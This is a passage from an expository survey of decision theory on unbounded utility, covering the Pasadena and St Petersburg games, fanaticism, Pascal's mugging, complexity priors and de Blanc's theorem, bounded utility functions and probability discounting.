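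Lauwers and Vallentyne conclude that the value of the new game is partly indeterminate. This is hard to accept, because each gain has changed by less than ten cents and the changes cancel out on average. If we add up the differences instead, the two games are equally good.

### Wilkinson's extension and the value of the future

In *Flummoxing expectations*, Wilkinson (2024) shows that these extensions of expected utility theory fail to rank some pairs of options even when the right answer seems obvious. He offers a stronger extension, Invariant Value Theory, which handles these cases but violates the independence axiom. He also proves that any theory that always satisfies independence must violate other conditions that he considers jointly at least as plausible. The orthodox theory treats the Allais choices as irrational because they violate independence. If Wilkinson is right, independence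 must have exceptions once these games are allowed.

One could still regard the Pasadena game as a curiosity, and Wilkinson accepts that we may be entitled to give it a probability of zero, perhaps because we know that nobody will ever play it. Ruling out any particular amount of value in the future would be overconfident, but that doesn't commit us to taking every possible probability distribution seriously.

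Wilkinson thinks a better reason to worry is that we have almost no evidence about what will happen beyond some date, perhaps a thousand or a billion years away. He argues that our evidence therefore supports a distribution in which extremely good and extremely bad totals are too likely for the average to exist. In the distribution he uses, which he calls the Aquila game, the chance that the total will exceed a given size falls only by about half when that size is quadrupled.

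If this is right, someone who judges actions by their expected total value can't say that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing. Both options include the same undefined prospect for the distant future. The repairs above handle some of these choices but not others:

- Saving the child adds the same amount to every outcome, so adding up the differences gives the right answer.
- Reducing the risk of extinction makes both extremely good and extremely bad futures more likely. The differences are then infinite in both directions and have no sum.
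- Principal values can handle that choice if good and bad futures are evenly balanced. If good futures are somewhat more likely than equally bad ones, the principal value is infinite, and so it can't show that making them more likely still would be an improvement.

Weak expectations are no help, because large totals are even more common than large payoffs in the Arroyo game.

A different attitude to risk can make these options comparable. Suppose someone is risk-averse about very good outcomes but risk-seeking about very bad ones, so that her utility flattens out in both directions. If it flattens quickly enough, each option has an average utility and they can all be compared. Wilkinson considers this a surprising argument for sensitivity to risk but rejects it, because he thinks a strong enough extension of expected value theory can also make the comparisons. He adds that the argument would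 impose this attitude to risk on people to make their options comparable, whereas Buchak's theory lets them choose according to their own attitudes.

Wilkinson's argument depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. A physical limit on how much life the future can contain would make the average finite, just as a limit on the bank's funds does in the St Petersburg game. But we would have to be certain of the limit, or at least think that exceeding it by large amounts is much less likely than his distribution implies.

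## Utility without an upper limit

If utility had an upper and a lower limit, every gamble would have a finite expected utility. Nobody could construct the St Petersburg or Pasadena game, because their prizes have to grow without limit, and the distant future, as Wilkinson describes it, would no longer make the value of saving a child undefined. Many philosophers still reject such limits, mainly for moral reasons.

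### One more life

The billionth life saved seems to matter as much as the first. If every life adds the same amount of value, the total has no upper limit. Utilitarians accept this explicitly, since they think that helping a million people is a million times as good as helping one of them to the same degree. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that giving priority to the badly off, or also caring about equality, doesn't automatically produce a limit. A limit on badness is even harder to accept, because it would imply that once there has been enough torture, another million years of it makes almost no difference.

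This is a strong argument about value, but it doesn't show that utility is unlimited. In the modern sense, utility represents preferences between gambles. Someone can think that saving two billion lives is exactly twice as good as saving one billion and still have a bounded utility function, because she dislikes taking risks with value itself. A defender of unlimited utility therefore also needs an argument about gambles.

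### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket gives 10^50,000 happy years with a probability of about two in 10²², and she dies that night.

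Every swap looked like a bargain, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that this doesn't depend on the numbers. Any theory of how good gambles are must accept at least one of the following:

- **Fanaticism.** For any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however small, some finite payoff at that probability is better. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
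- **Timidity.** There are cases in which a very slight fall in the probability of a payoff outweighs any increase in its size, or at least cancels it out. This holds however strictly we define "very slight".
- **Intransitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, although A is not better than C.

If timidity is false, we can start with any sure payoff, lower its probability slightly, and more than make up for that with a larger payoff. We can repeat this until, after a finite number of steps, the probability is as small as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original sure payoff, so fanaticism is true.

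An expected utility maximizer is fanatical exactly when their utility has no upper limit. Buchak's theory is also fanatical if utility has no upper limit, because her risk function gives every positive probability some weight, and a prize with enough utility can compensate however small the weight is.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, treats the paradox as a reason to put decision theory aside when values are huge. People managed without the theory for most of history, and a tool that fails in extreme cases can still be useful in ordinary ones. But the woman still has to decide when to stop swapping. If she stops, she turns down a swap that seems just as good as the ones she accepted, and putting the theory aside doesn't explain why.

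### Defending fanaticism

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, oppose preferences like the fanatic's, but for reasons other than how unattractive the last ticket seems. They don't trust intuitions of this kind, and they cite a well-known experiment in which one group of people would pay as much to save 2,000 birds as another group would pay to save 20,000. People who respond to numbers this way are unlikely to have reliable intuitions about 10^50,000 years.

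Wilkinson went further and defended fanaticism in a 2022 article. One of his arguments, which Beckstead and Thomas also give, concerns places we can't affect. Suppose we can create happy lives in our own galaxy, and an unknown number of people may live in another. According to any timid theory, what might exist there can matter so much that creating a trillion times as many lives here, with a trillion times the probability, is no improvement. It seems absurd that we would have to study distant galaxies before deciding what to do in our own.

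Wilkinson also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance will sometimes be in a very odd position. She must judge a risky option better than a safe one while she is ignorant about a distant civilization, even though she may know that she would judge the safe option better whatever she learned about it. A fanatic's preferences seem more stable, since she can compare the two options without knowing anything about distant civilizations.

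### Pascal's mugging

The hardest case for fanatics is a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2007 and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom adapted in 2009. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it.

The mugger gives his number as 3↑↑↑↑3, using a compact notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 means 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and the mugger's number has one more arrow than that.

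The mugger is almost certainly lying. But if each death is equally bad, someone who maximizes expected utility should pay unless she thinks the probability of the threat being real is less than roughly one divided by the number of victims. It is hard to justify that much confidence that he is lying, because it would far exceed her confidence that she understood him. Even if she is that confident, he can add another arrow to the number of victims, which raises the confidence she needs.

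She might reply that paying could be just as dangerous, since another powerful being may punish people who give in to threats. The two dangers would cancel out only if they were exactly equal. With numbers this large, the slightest difference between their probabilities outweighs everything else she cares about.

The better reply is that larger threats are less believable. This works if their probability falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises. But the mugger can make his threat vastly worse by adding one symbol, so it is not obvious why her doubt should grow as fast.

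A fanatic who considers only finite stakes is still committed to the conclusion of Pascal's wager about God, that any chance of an infinite reward, however remote, beats every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas show that if, for any sure lifespan, she prefers a tiny chance of some finite number of happy years, she must also prefer the same chance of living forever, which is at least as good. The argument doesn't require her to assign infinite utility to anything.

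### A ticket better than all its prizes

Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St Petersburg game. A stranger in Long Beach offers to trade her $100 and his own ticket, which is for a separate game with the same prizes, for hers. The round trip by taxi costs $50, so she goes. On the stranger's porch she learns from her phone that his game is over. The first head came on the fourth toss, so his ticket pays $16. She would now rather keep her own unplayed ticket than have $116, so she goes home $50 poorer.

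She would have done the same whatever his ticket paid, because she values an unplayed ticket more than any finite sum. By setting out, she guaranteed herself a $50 loss.

If she foresees this, she will stay at home, but the stranger can exploit her foresight with a different offer. Suppose he will visit her, tell her how her ticket turned out, and then let her pay $100 to swap it for his unplayed one. She knows she will make the swap whatever he tells her, so she pays $50 now to prevent the visit, although she could have listened to him, kept her ticket and paid nothing.

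People who make the Allais choices in two stages have a similar problem, but they violate the sure-thing principle, which Lin satisfies for gambles with finitely many outcomes. She violates a version that allows infinitely many, which Russell and Isaacs call the countable sure-thing principle. It applies to any list of events, possibly infinite, such that exactly one will happen and each has positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given each event, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also better given one of them, B is better overall.

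Lin prefers her own ticket given any result of the stranger's game, and she prefers his ticket given any result of her own game. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

Countable independence extends the independence axiom in the same way. If we mix infinitely many gambles and replace each with a better one, the mixture must improve. The St Petersburg game is a mixture of its prizes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Lin thinks a fresh game is better than any of these prizes. If we replace every prize with a fresh game, the mixture should be better than the original game. But a mixture of identical St Petersburg games is a St Petersburg game, so the game would have to be better than itself.

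Russell and Isaacs think that anyone who accepts the usual arguments for the finite principles should accept the infinite ones too. The usual advice is not to choose a worse strategy just because one has learned something, and this applies however many things one might have learned. Someone about to look out of a window can't make a finite list of everything she might see. Other philosophers reply that infinite cases are special, because when there are infinitely many strategies, each may be worse than some other. But in Lin's case, no other strategy beat staying at home.

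This argument does not count against Buchak, who already rejects the finite principle. But anyone who uses money pumps against her while defending unlimited utility has to explain why paying to avoid free information is irrational in the Allais case but acceptable for Lin.

Russell and Isaacs leave open the possibility of infinite utility. They imagine Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She always chooses the best chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. For her the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, but her preferences still satisfy countable independence. The principle does exclude an endless series of gambles in which each is at least twice as good, relative to some fixed baseline, as the one before.

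In defence of fanaticism, Wilkinson objected to preferences that a person would give up whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, but Jeffrey Sanford Russell argued in 2023 that fanatics face the same objection. Suppose Lin's ticket pays an extra dollar whatever happens. Given any result of her game, her ticket is still not better than the stranger's unplayed one. If her preferences must match those she would have after learning any possible result, her ticket is not better overall. But it offers the same chances of the same prizes as his, plus a dollar, so it stochastically dominates his. A fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance therefore has to make an exception to Wilkinson's principle, which makes the principle a much weaker reason for becoming a fanatic.

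### Proofs from weaker premises

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has given related proofs that assume neither a utility function nor that every pair of gambles can be ranked. The simplest has three premises:

1. No two gambles are each better than the other.
2. There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. In other words, an even chance of the next outcome, and otherwise the worst outcome in the series, is better than the present outcome for certain.
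3. If we divide a gamble into parts, even infinitely many, and replace every part with something better, the whole gamble improves.

Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, a 1/4 chance of saving one life, a 1/8 chance of saving three, and so on, with each further outcome saving three times as many lives at half the probability. If each outcome is replaced with an even chance of the next one or of saving nobody, every replacement is an improvement according to the second premise. Half of the total probability now goes to saving nobody, so that chance is still 1/2. The chance of saving one life is half the old chance of saving nobody, or 1/4, and the chance of saving three is half the old chance of saving one, or 1/8. The same holds for every later outcome, so the new gamble is identical to the old one, although the third premise implies that it is better.

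If outcomes can be both good and bad without limit, a weaker third premise is enough. It says that a gamble can't be better than doing nothing if all its parts are worse than doing nothing, and can't be worse if all its parts are better. Consider this gamble:

| Lives | 1 saved | 3 lost | 9 saved | 27 lost | 81 saved | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
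| Lives × probability | +0.5 | −0.75 | +1.125 | −1.69 | +2.53 | … |

If we group the outcomes in pairs, starting with the first, every pair loses more lives on average than it saves, so the gamble can't be better than doing nothing. If we leave the first outcome by itself and pair the rest, the first outcome saves lives and every pair saves more than it loses on average, so the gamble can't be worse than doing nothing. Small improvements to the first outcome don't change either conclusion. If we assume slightly more, that a gamble made entirely of worse parts is worse and one made entirely of better parts is better, we get a contradiction.

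The Pasadena game has a similar structure, but the difficulty there was finding its value. Here the two groupings support opposite verdicts, and each relies on a rule that seems hard to question. Someone who thinks there is no limit to how many lives can be saved or lost is likely to accept both kinds of outcome, so the second proof is more serious for her.

### Equal chances, unequal value

Most theories assume that two gambles are equally good if they give the same chances of the same prizes. In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that unlimited utility puts this assumption in doubt too. Suppose someone values every dollar equally. Ticket Z is an ordinary St Petersburg ticket. Tickets X and Y depend on the same tosses and on one toss of a second coin.

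| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z, either way | $2 | $4 | $8 | $16 |
| X if the second coin lands heads | $4 | $8 | $16 | $32 |
| X if the second coin lands tails | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Y if the second coin lands heads | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Y if the second coin lands tails | $4 | $8 | $16 | $32 |

X, Y and Z each pay $2 half the time, $4 a quarter of the time, $8 an eighth of the time and so on. If X and Y were each exactly as good as Z, exchanging two copies of Z for one X and one Y should bring no gain. But in every column, X and Y together pay $2 more than two copies of Z.

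Seidenfeld and colleagues use a theory of Bruno de Finetti's in which an agent can put a finite price on the difference between two gambles even if each is worth more than any finite sum. Suppose three such gambles, X, Y and Z, offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, but X and Y together always pay $2 more than twice what Z pays. The prices of the differences have to add up, so X − Z and Y − Z must together be worth $2, and at least one of X and Y must be better than Z. In this theory, preferences therefore depend on more than the probabilities and utilities of the outcomes.

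Denying that the differences add up conflicts with the idea that what happens in one galaxy shouldn't affect how we rank our options in another. Suppose the prizes are happy lives, and X and Y determine how many people live in two separate galaxies. By this idea, we can replace Z with X in the first galaxy and then Z with Y in the second. Neither replacement should make any difference, but together they guarantee two extra lives. Beckstead and Thomas relied on a similar independence between galaxies to argue against timidity. Russell's 2023 criticism also applies here, because the general principle behind their argument conflicts with fanaticism.

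### What a defender can give up

The least disruptive option is to put no upper limit on the utility of outcomes in general, but to exclude any single gamble whose possible outcomes have no such limit. *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) attributes this approach to von Neumann and Morgenstern, Richard Jeffrey and, more recently, Frank Hong. The proofs above then fail because they all need one of the excluded gambles.

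The drawback is that people don't choose what they are uncertain about. Parents deciding how to raise a child can't name a largest effect the child might have on the world. Even if each choice the child later faces has only finitely many possible results, there may be no limit to the choices the child could face, in which case the parents' decision has infinitely many possible results.

*Utility need not be bounded* proposes axioms that yield a probability measure and a utility function, as Savage's do, but allow utility to be unlimited. It treats acts with infinite expected utility as only "second-class citizens", much as mathematicians treat functions whose integral is infinite. Savage's framework can therefore do without a limit, though someone choosing between two acts with infinite expected utility still needs a way to compare them.

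Goodsell accepts these gambles and gives up the countable sure-thing principle. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) sets out axioms that keep stochastic dominance and ordinary independence, and proves that they are consistent. Goodsell later adds a symmetry rule. The ranking of gambles must stay the same if we multiply every utility by the same positive number or add the same amount to each, and it must reverse if we reverse the sign of every utility.

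The consistency proof shows that unlimited utility need not be incoherent, but an agent who follows the theory can behave like Lin. For an agent that takes every computable hypothesis seriously, every choice may contain a St Petersburg ticket, so a defender may not be able to dismiss the problem on the grounds that nobody ever meets one.

### Probabilities that fall with program length

A complexity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts what will happen, and shorter programs get more probability. In the usual version, which goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, each extra bit of length halves a program's probability, so a program of n bits has a probability of about 2^(−n). The aim is to prefer simple explanations without excluding any that a computer could express.

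Short programs can produce very large numbers, as the mugger's notation illustrates. Let B(n) be the largest number that any program of at most n bits prints before it stops. B grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Suppose some program could calculate a number f(n) at least as large as B(n) for every n. We could then write a program that prints f(n) + 1. This program has to contain n, but writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. It would print a number larger than B(n), which contradicts the definition of B(n).

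Suppose utility equals the number of happy lives. The hypothesis that an action will lead to B(n) happy lives has a probability of at least about 2^(−n), so it contributes at least about 2^(−n) × B(n) to the action's expected utility. These contributions grow without limit as n increases, so their sum can't converge.

Diminishing marginal utility doesn't help unless utility has a limit. Even if utility is the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of lives, B(n) eventually exceeds the number of lives needed for a utility of 2^n, because a computer can calculate that number from n. Menger had to design a new set of prizes for each utility function, whereas a complexity prior already includes suitable prizes for all the computable utility functions.

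Peter de Blanc published a general theorem of this kind in 2007. The agent gives the environment an input and gets an output, on which its utility depends. De Blanc makes the following assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function from inputs to outputs that fits the finite data it has seen.
- Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability, and some computable function gives a positive lower bound for these probabilities. The probabilities themselves needn't be computable.
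- The size of the utility, whether positive or negative, is always at least as great as the value of some computable function that has no upper limit.

If a utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every input fails to converge and is therefore undefined. More evidence doesn't solve the problem, because any finite set of observations is compatible with programs that reproduce those observations and then do something enormous. The extra instructions add only a fixed number of bits to a program's length.

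In 2009 de Blanc extended the result to agents that interact with an environment repeatedly. His proof relies on further assumptions, one of which he acknowledged might be implausible. If they hold and utility is unbounded, every policy has an undefined expected utility, so an agent that compares policies by expected utility has no basis for choosing among them.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses a complexity prior over computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In its standard form, each reward has an upper limit, and the agent either discounts later rewards or stops counting them after some time. The total reward therefore has an upper limit too, so De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply. If we replaced those rewards with an unlimited count of happy lives, AIXI could no longer rank its actions.

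Cole Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to a wider class of utility functions in 2025, so that the agent's utility can depend on its whole history instead of a stream of rewards. Their main concern was hypotheses that predict only the beginning of a history. The agent can interpret the missing part as a chance of death or as something it knows nothing about. Neither interpretation makes de Blanc's sums converge, because the hypotheses that keep predicting can still predict histories with unlimited utility.

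A more direct answer is to reject the assumption about probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that if a hypothesis lets one person decide the fate of N others, its probability should also be divided by about N, since very few people could be in that position. A hypothesis of n bits then contributes at most about 2^(−n) to expected utility, however many lives are at stake, so the sum converges and the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

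This penalty works better for threats against people than for other stakes. For example, a single mind might enjoy an enormously long life even if there were few others whose position the agent could have occupied. The penalty can also make an agent impossible to convince. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky and shows her the people he is holding. If their number is written with three arrows, no evidence she could gather in her lifetime would overcome such a low prior probability, and she would have to keep believing he was lying.

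## Utility with an upper limit

A limit on utility keeps every expected utility finite without changing any probabilities. Suppose utility can never rise above 1 or fall below −1. An outcome with probability p then adds at most p to a gamble's value, however good it is. The mugger soon gains almost nothing by adding arrows to the number he names.

### Savage's seventh axiom

An upper limit on utility follows from Savage's axioms, though it may look like a rule invented to get rid of awkward cases. His seventh axiom, P7, concerns acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Roughly, if one act is at least as good as every outcome that another act might have, the first act is at least as good as the second.

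Suppose utility had no upper limit, and compare two St Petersburg tickets that depend on the same tosses. They pay the same prizes, except that the second pays 3 units instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads, so the second is better. But the first ticket is better than any single prize, including every prize the second offers, so by P7 it is at least as good as the second, which is a contradiction. The contradiction can't arise if utility has a limit, because then no ticket is better than all its prizes.

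Savage did not foresee this consequence, which he and Peter Fishburn discovered later and Fishburn published in 1970. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom has a similar effect if we apply it to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The St Petersburg game is better than saving one life, which is better than nothing. But any chance of playing the game, however small, has infinite expected utility, so no mixture of the game and nothing is exactly as good as saving one life, which violates the axiom.

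Defenders of an upper limit conclude that unlimited utility was never a real option. They hold that a utility function only represents preferences, so we can't first assume that every life adds the same utility and then ask which axioms to keep.

In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Wakker (1993) proves a version of Savage's theorem that allows unbounded utility. He relaxes only one axiom, the requirement that the agent can compare all acts. Preferences need only cover a smaller set, which includes every act with finitely many outcomes. Each act in the set must be exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes. If an act is better than one with finitely many outcomes, it must stay better when we lower all its outcomes above some sufficiently high level to that level. A matching condition applies to very bad outcomes. These conditions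 exclude the St Petersburg game but allow, for example, a normal distribution, which has no largest or smallest outcome.

Since P7 holds in this theorem, Wakker attributes the upper limit on utility to completeness, which he considers the most questionable condition in decision theory. He knows of no sensible way to rank all acts once some have infinite or undefined expected utility.

Both sides can accept both theorems, but they disagree about whether a rational agent must be able to rank every gamble. Wakker's answer suits a statistician, who can choose which distributions to work with. It is little help to an agent with a complexity prior and unbounded utility, because all of the agent's options may be gambles of the kind Wakker excludes.

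### A function with a ceiling

A simple bounded function is u(v) = v/(v + k), where v is the amount of value, measured here in happy lives, and k is a fixed number. Utility is 0 with no lives and ½ with k lives, and it approaches 1 as the number grows. For miserable lives we can use the mirror image, which falls towards −1. In the table, k is one billion.

| Happy lives | Utility | Value of one more life, compared with the first |
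|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 99.8% |
| 100 million | 0.091 | 83% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 25% |
| 10 billion | 0.909 | 0.8% |
| 100 billion | 0.990 | 0.01% |
| 1 trillion | 0.999 | 0.0001% |

The function is almost a straight line far below k and almost flat far above it. Two million lives have 1.998 times the utility of one million, so an agent choosing between programmes that save a few thousand people will behave almost exactly as if every life counted equally. All the lives beyond the first trillion together add less than 0.001 to utility.

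For an agent starting from nothing, a one-in-a-billion chance of any number of lives is worth at most about one life. A St Petersburg game that pays 2, 4, 8 lives and so on is worth about 29 lives. The agent still prefers some tiny chances to a sure good, but only if the sure good is small enough.

The blog post *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests applying another bounded function, the arctangent, to total welfare. It notes that this can rank any gamble over finite populations but doesn't work for infinite ones.

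### Near the ceiling and the floor

With k at one billion, a trillion happy lives for certain have a utility slightly above 0.999. A 99.9% chance of a larger number, and a 0.1% chance of none, has a utility below 0.999 however large that number is. An agent that starts with a trillion lives therefore refuses a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything, however large the possible gain. If it starts with 10^18 lives, it refuses even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything.

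In a stranger case from Beckstead and Thomas, a headache is as bad as a millionth of a happy life is good. One coin toss gives 10^25 happy lives on heads and one headache on tails. A second gives vastly more happy lives on heads and two headaches on tails. The extra lives add less than 10^(−16) to utility on heads, while the extra headache subtracts about 10^(−15) on tails. So the agent chooses the first coin toss, however many extra lives the second offers.

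The floor has the opposite effect. The agent would rather accept a 99.9% chance of 10^100 miserable lives and a 0.1% chance of none than a trillion miserable lives for certain. By a similar argument, it may accept an even chance of vastly more misery in exchange for an even chance of one more lollipop.

Caution near the upper limit can at least pass for prudence. Near the lower limit, bounded utility can favor making a catastrophe immeasurably worse for a slim chance of escaping it, which is much harder to defend. Removing only the lower limit avoids this problem, but then a mugger who threatens harm instead of promising benefits can again demand anything he likes.

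### Ancient Egypt

Average utilitarians judge a population by its average well-being, so on their view, whether a couple today should have a child may depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Critics find this absurd, since the couple can't affect ancient Egypt. Someone who cares about total well-being avoids this objection if utility is unlimited, but faces a version of it if utility has an upper limit.

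With the function above, adding b happy lives to every outcome affects choices in the same way as raising k by b. Suppose the agent can either create a billion happy lives for certain or take a 60% chance of creating three billion. If there are no other lives, the sure option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble 0.45. If there have already been ten billion happy lives, the figures are 0.917 and 0.921, so the agent should gamble.

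A defender of bounded utility can reply that this rarely matters. Learning about the past changes the function's curvature, but the function is still almost straight over a few thousand lives, so the agent's choices between ordinary options will be much the same whatever archaeologists find.

This defence fails when an option's success is linked to how well things go elsewhere. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the past contained 100 billion happy lives, and a 10% chance that its good and bad lives cancelled out. One project will save a million people only if the past was good, and another will save a thousand people only if the good and bad lives cancelled out. The agent prefers the second project, because an additional life counts for about 10,000 times as much when the total is near zero.

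It is hard to think of a real project that depends on ancient history in this way, but many depend on the future. An agent with this utility function would give very little weight to anything that helps only if civilization flourishes.

It could avoid this by counting only the difference its own choice makes. But it would then begin each choice on the steep part of the curve, so a mugger who came back every day could collect a small payment each time. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that judging each choice separately sometimes leads to dominated combinations of choices. CARA utility is an exception, but it is bounded above and not below.

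### Wilkinson's version of the objection

Wilkinson raises a similar dependence as an objection to everyone who rejects fanaticism, whether or not they use a bounded function. Suppose a safe option creates v happy lives for certain, while a risky one has a tiny chance ε of creating some enormous number and otherwise creates none. For some v and ε, someone who rejects fanaticism prefers the safe option however large that number is. Now suppose they are also uncertain about the value of life in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither option affects.

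The safe option brings the overall total up to a given level u only if the Indus Valley's value falls short of u by v or less. The risky option can do so however large the shortfall, as long as the prize is won and is large enough. If our uncertainty about the Indus Valley is spread widely enough, then for every u the chance of a shortfall of v or less is smaller than ε times the chance of any shortfall. With a large enough prize, the risky option then stochastically dominates the safe one.

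Someone might accept stochastic dominance but think that a known past should never affect her choice. She would therefore have to spend years on excavations before she could take the safe option, even though she already knows that she would prefer it after the excavations.

An agent with bounded utility avoids this last problem. The expected utility of each option is an average over everything the agent might learn, so if it prefers the risky option now, it must still prefer that option after some possible discoveries. The excavations might therefore give it useful information. But it has to accept that facts about the Indus Valley matter to its choice, which Wilkinson finds more absurd than fanaticism.

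Fanatics can't claim that their choices are completely independent of distant facts either. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, lists among the arguments against fanaticism a conflict between stochastic dominance and separability, the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on things that none of the options affect. If so, anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must sometimes let such things matter. The dependence is more obvious with a bounded utility function because it arises even when the past is fully known.

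### Better for everyone, but worse overall

A limit on utility can also set a group's interests against those of all its members. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, one gamble is better overall than another if, judged before we know how they turn out, it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Petra Kosonen's thesis, *Tiny probabilities of vast value*, shows that the principle fails if we rank populations by total well-being and then apply a bounded utility function to the total.

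Suppose a billion people can either each have 50 happy years for certain or share the result of a single coin toss, which gives each of them 110 happy years on heads and none on tails. If we measure each person's good by her average number of happy years, the toss is better for everyone, because it gives an average of 55 years rather than 50. But if we count 50 happy years as one life and take k to be a billion, the sure option has an expected utility of 0.5 and the toss only 0.34.

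People may be cautious about their own lives too, in which case the toss may not be better for them. The conflict would remain, because the value to the group of one person's gains also depends on how everyone else is doing. Suppose a coin will decide whether 100 billion strangers have happy lives or merely neutral ones, and nobody can influence it. Alice is offered a bet on the same coin that will give her ten more happy years on heads and cost her one happy day on tails. Almost anyone would want this bet, and it affects nobody else. But on heads the total is already so high that an extra day counts for only about a ten-thousandth of what it counts for on tails. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so the possible gain counts for less than the one day she might lose, and the bet is bad overall.

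Kosonen proves that the conflict arises whatever Alice's attitude to risk. Suppose Alice is offered a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of well-being. If the bet were never worse overall than leaving things alone, however well off the rest of the population was, each step up in total well-being would add at least as much utility as the one before, and utility would have no upper limit. If the bet were never better than leaving things alone, utility would have no lower limit. If utility has both limits, the bet is worse overall in some populations and better in others, although its value to Alice is the same in all of them.

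An upper limit on utility is particularly awkward for utilitarians. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if each individual's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the group respects a Pareto principle, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Many utilitarians consider this one of the best arguments for their view. But a sum has no upper limit if there is no limit to how many people might exist. A utilitarian who puts an upper limit on utility therefore has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises and can no longer rely on his argument.

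Ranking populations by their average well-being would avoid the conflict. If there is a limit to how well one life can go, the average is limited too, so no further curve is needed to bound it. But the original ancient Egypt objection returns. Ranking by the average also implies that adding a few miserable people can be better than adding many moderately happy ones, because the few may lower the average less.

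### What is limited, and where

Some of these drawbacks depend on what is limited. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) distinguishes a limit on how good outcomes can be from a limit on the utility function an agent uses to make choices.

Goodness itself might have a limit. One could think that a universe already full of every kind of worthwhile life gains little from more such lives. On this view, the agent in the headache case isn't giving up anything important, because the two outcomes on heads are almost equally good. A limit is more plausible for pleasures and achievements than for suffering, because a person in agony is no better off when many others have suffered in the same way.

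If the agent's utility has a limit but value does not, the curve represents caution about value, and the agent needs a reason to become cautious at one amount of value rather than another. Wilkinson objects that a theory of total well-being has no natural unit, so it gives no reason to pick a billion lives rather than a thousand or a trillion. He thinks that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when we multiply all their values by the same positive number. With k at one billion, the agent violates this principle, because it prefers a sure billion lives to a 60% chance of three billion but prefers a 60% chance of three million to a sure million.

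A person can reply that k describes her own attitude to risk and needs no more justification than Buchak's risk function does. This reply is less satisfying when she is choosing on behalf of everyone, since people with different values of k will disagree and there may be no way to say who is right.

The protection the ceiling provides also depends on k. If k is 10^30 lives, a chance of one in 10^20 of a large enough prize is worth almost ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive. Lowering k reduces what a mugger can extract, but the timid choices that occur near the ceiling then begin at smaller stakes. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable if we try to satisfy them in full generality. A bounded function satisfies them only in part, because any chance of a great prize, however small, is still at least as good as some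 small enough sure good.

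## Ignoring very small probabilities

Under probability discounting, an agent treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero when choosing. Unlike a bounded utility function, which limits what outcomes can be worth, this approach allows every life to count as much as the last, however many there are. The mugger can't sway his victim by naming a larger number, because the victim ignores the chance that he is telling the truth.

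### Thresholds from Bernoulli to Monton

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this as an answer to the game he had invented, writing that we must neglect very improbable cases "although they can give a very great expectation". According to *Tiny probabilities of vast value*, the naturalist Buffon put the threshold at one in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within the day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily chances of death of a man of 47 and a man of 37, which he thought nobody worried about. In the twentieth century the mathematician Émile Borel treated chances below one in a million as negligible in everyday life.

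Any such threshold makes the St Petersburg game worth a finite amount. With Buffon's threshold, the player ignores every prize that takes more than 13 tosses. Each of the remaining prizes adds $1 to the average, so the game is worth about $13. With Condorcet's, it is worth about $17.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational person may ignore small enough probabilities, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that a rational person must do so. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 or 51 times in a row, though he thinks people may reasonably choose different ones. Smith wanted a sensible price for the Pasadena game. With Buffon's threshold, only the game's first 13 payoffs count, so there is no infinite series to reorder. The game is then worth 73 cents.

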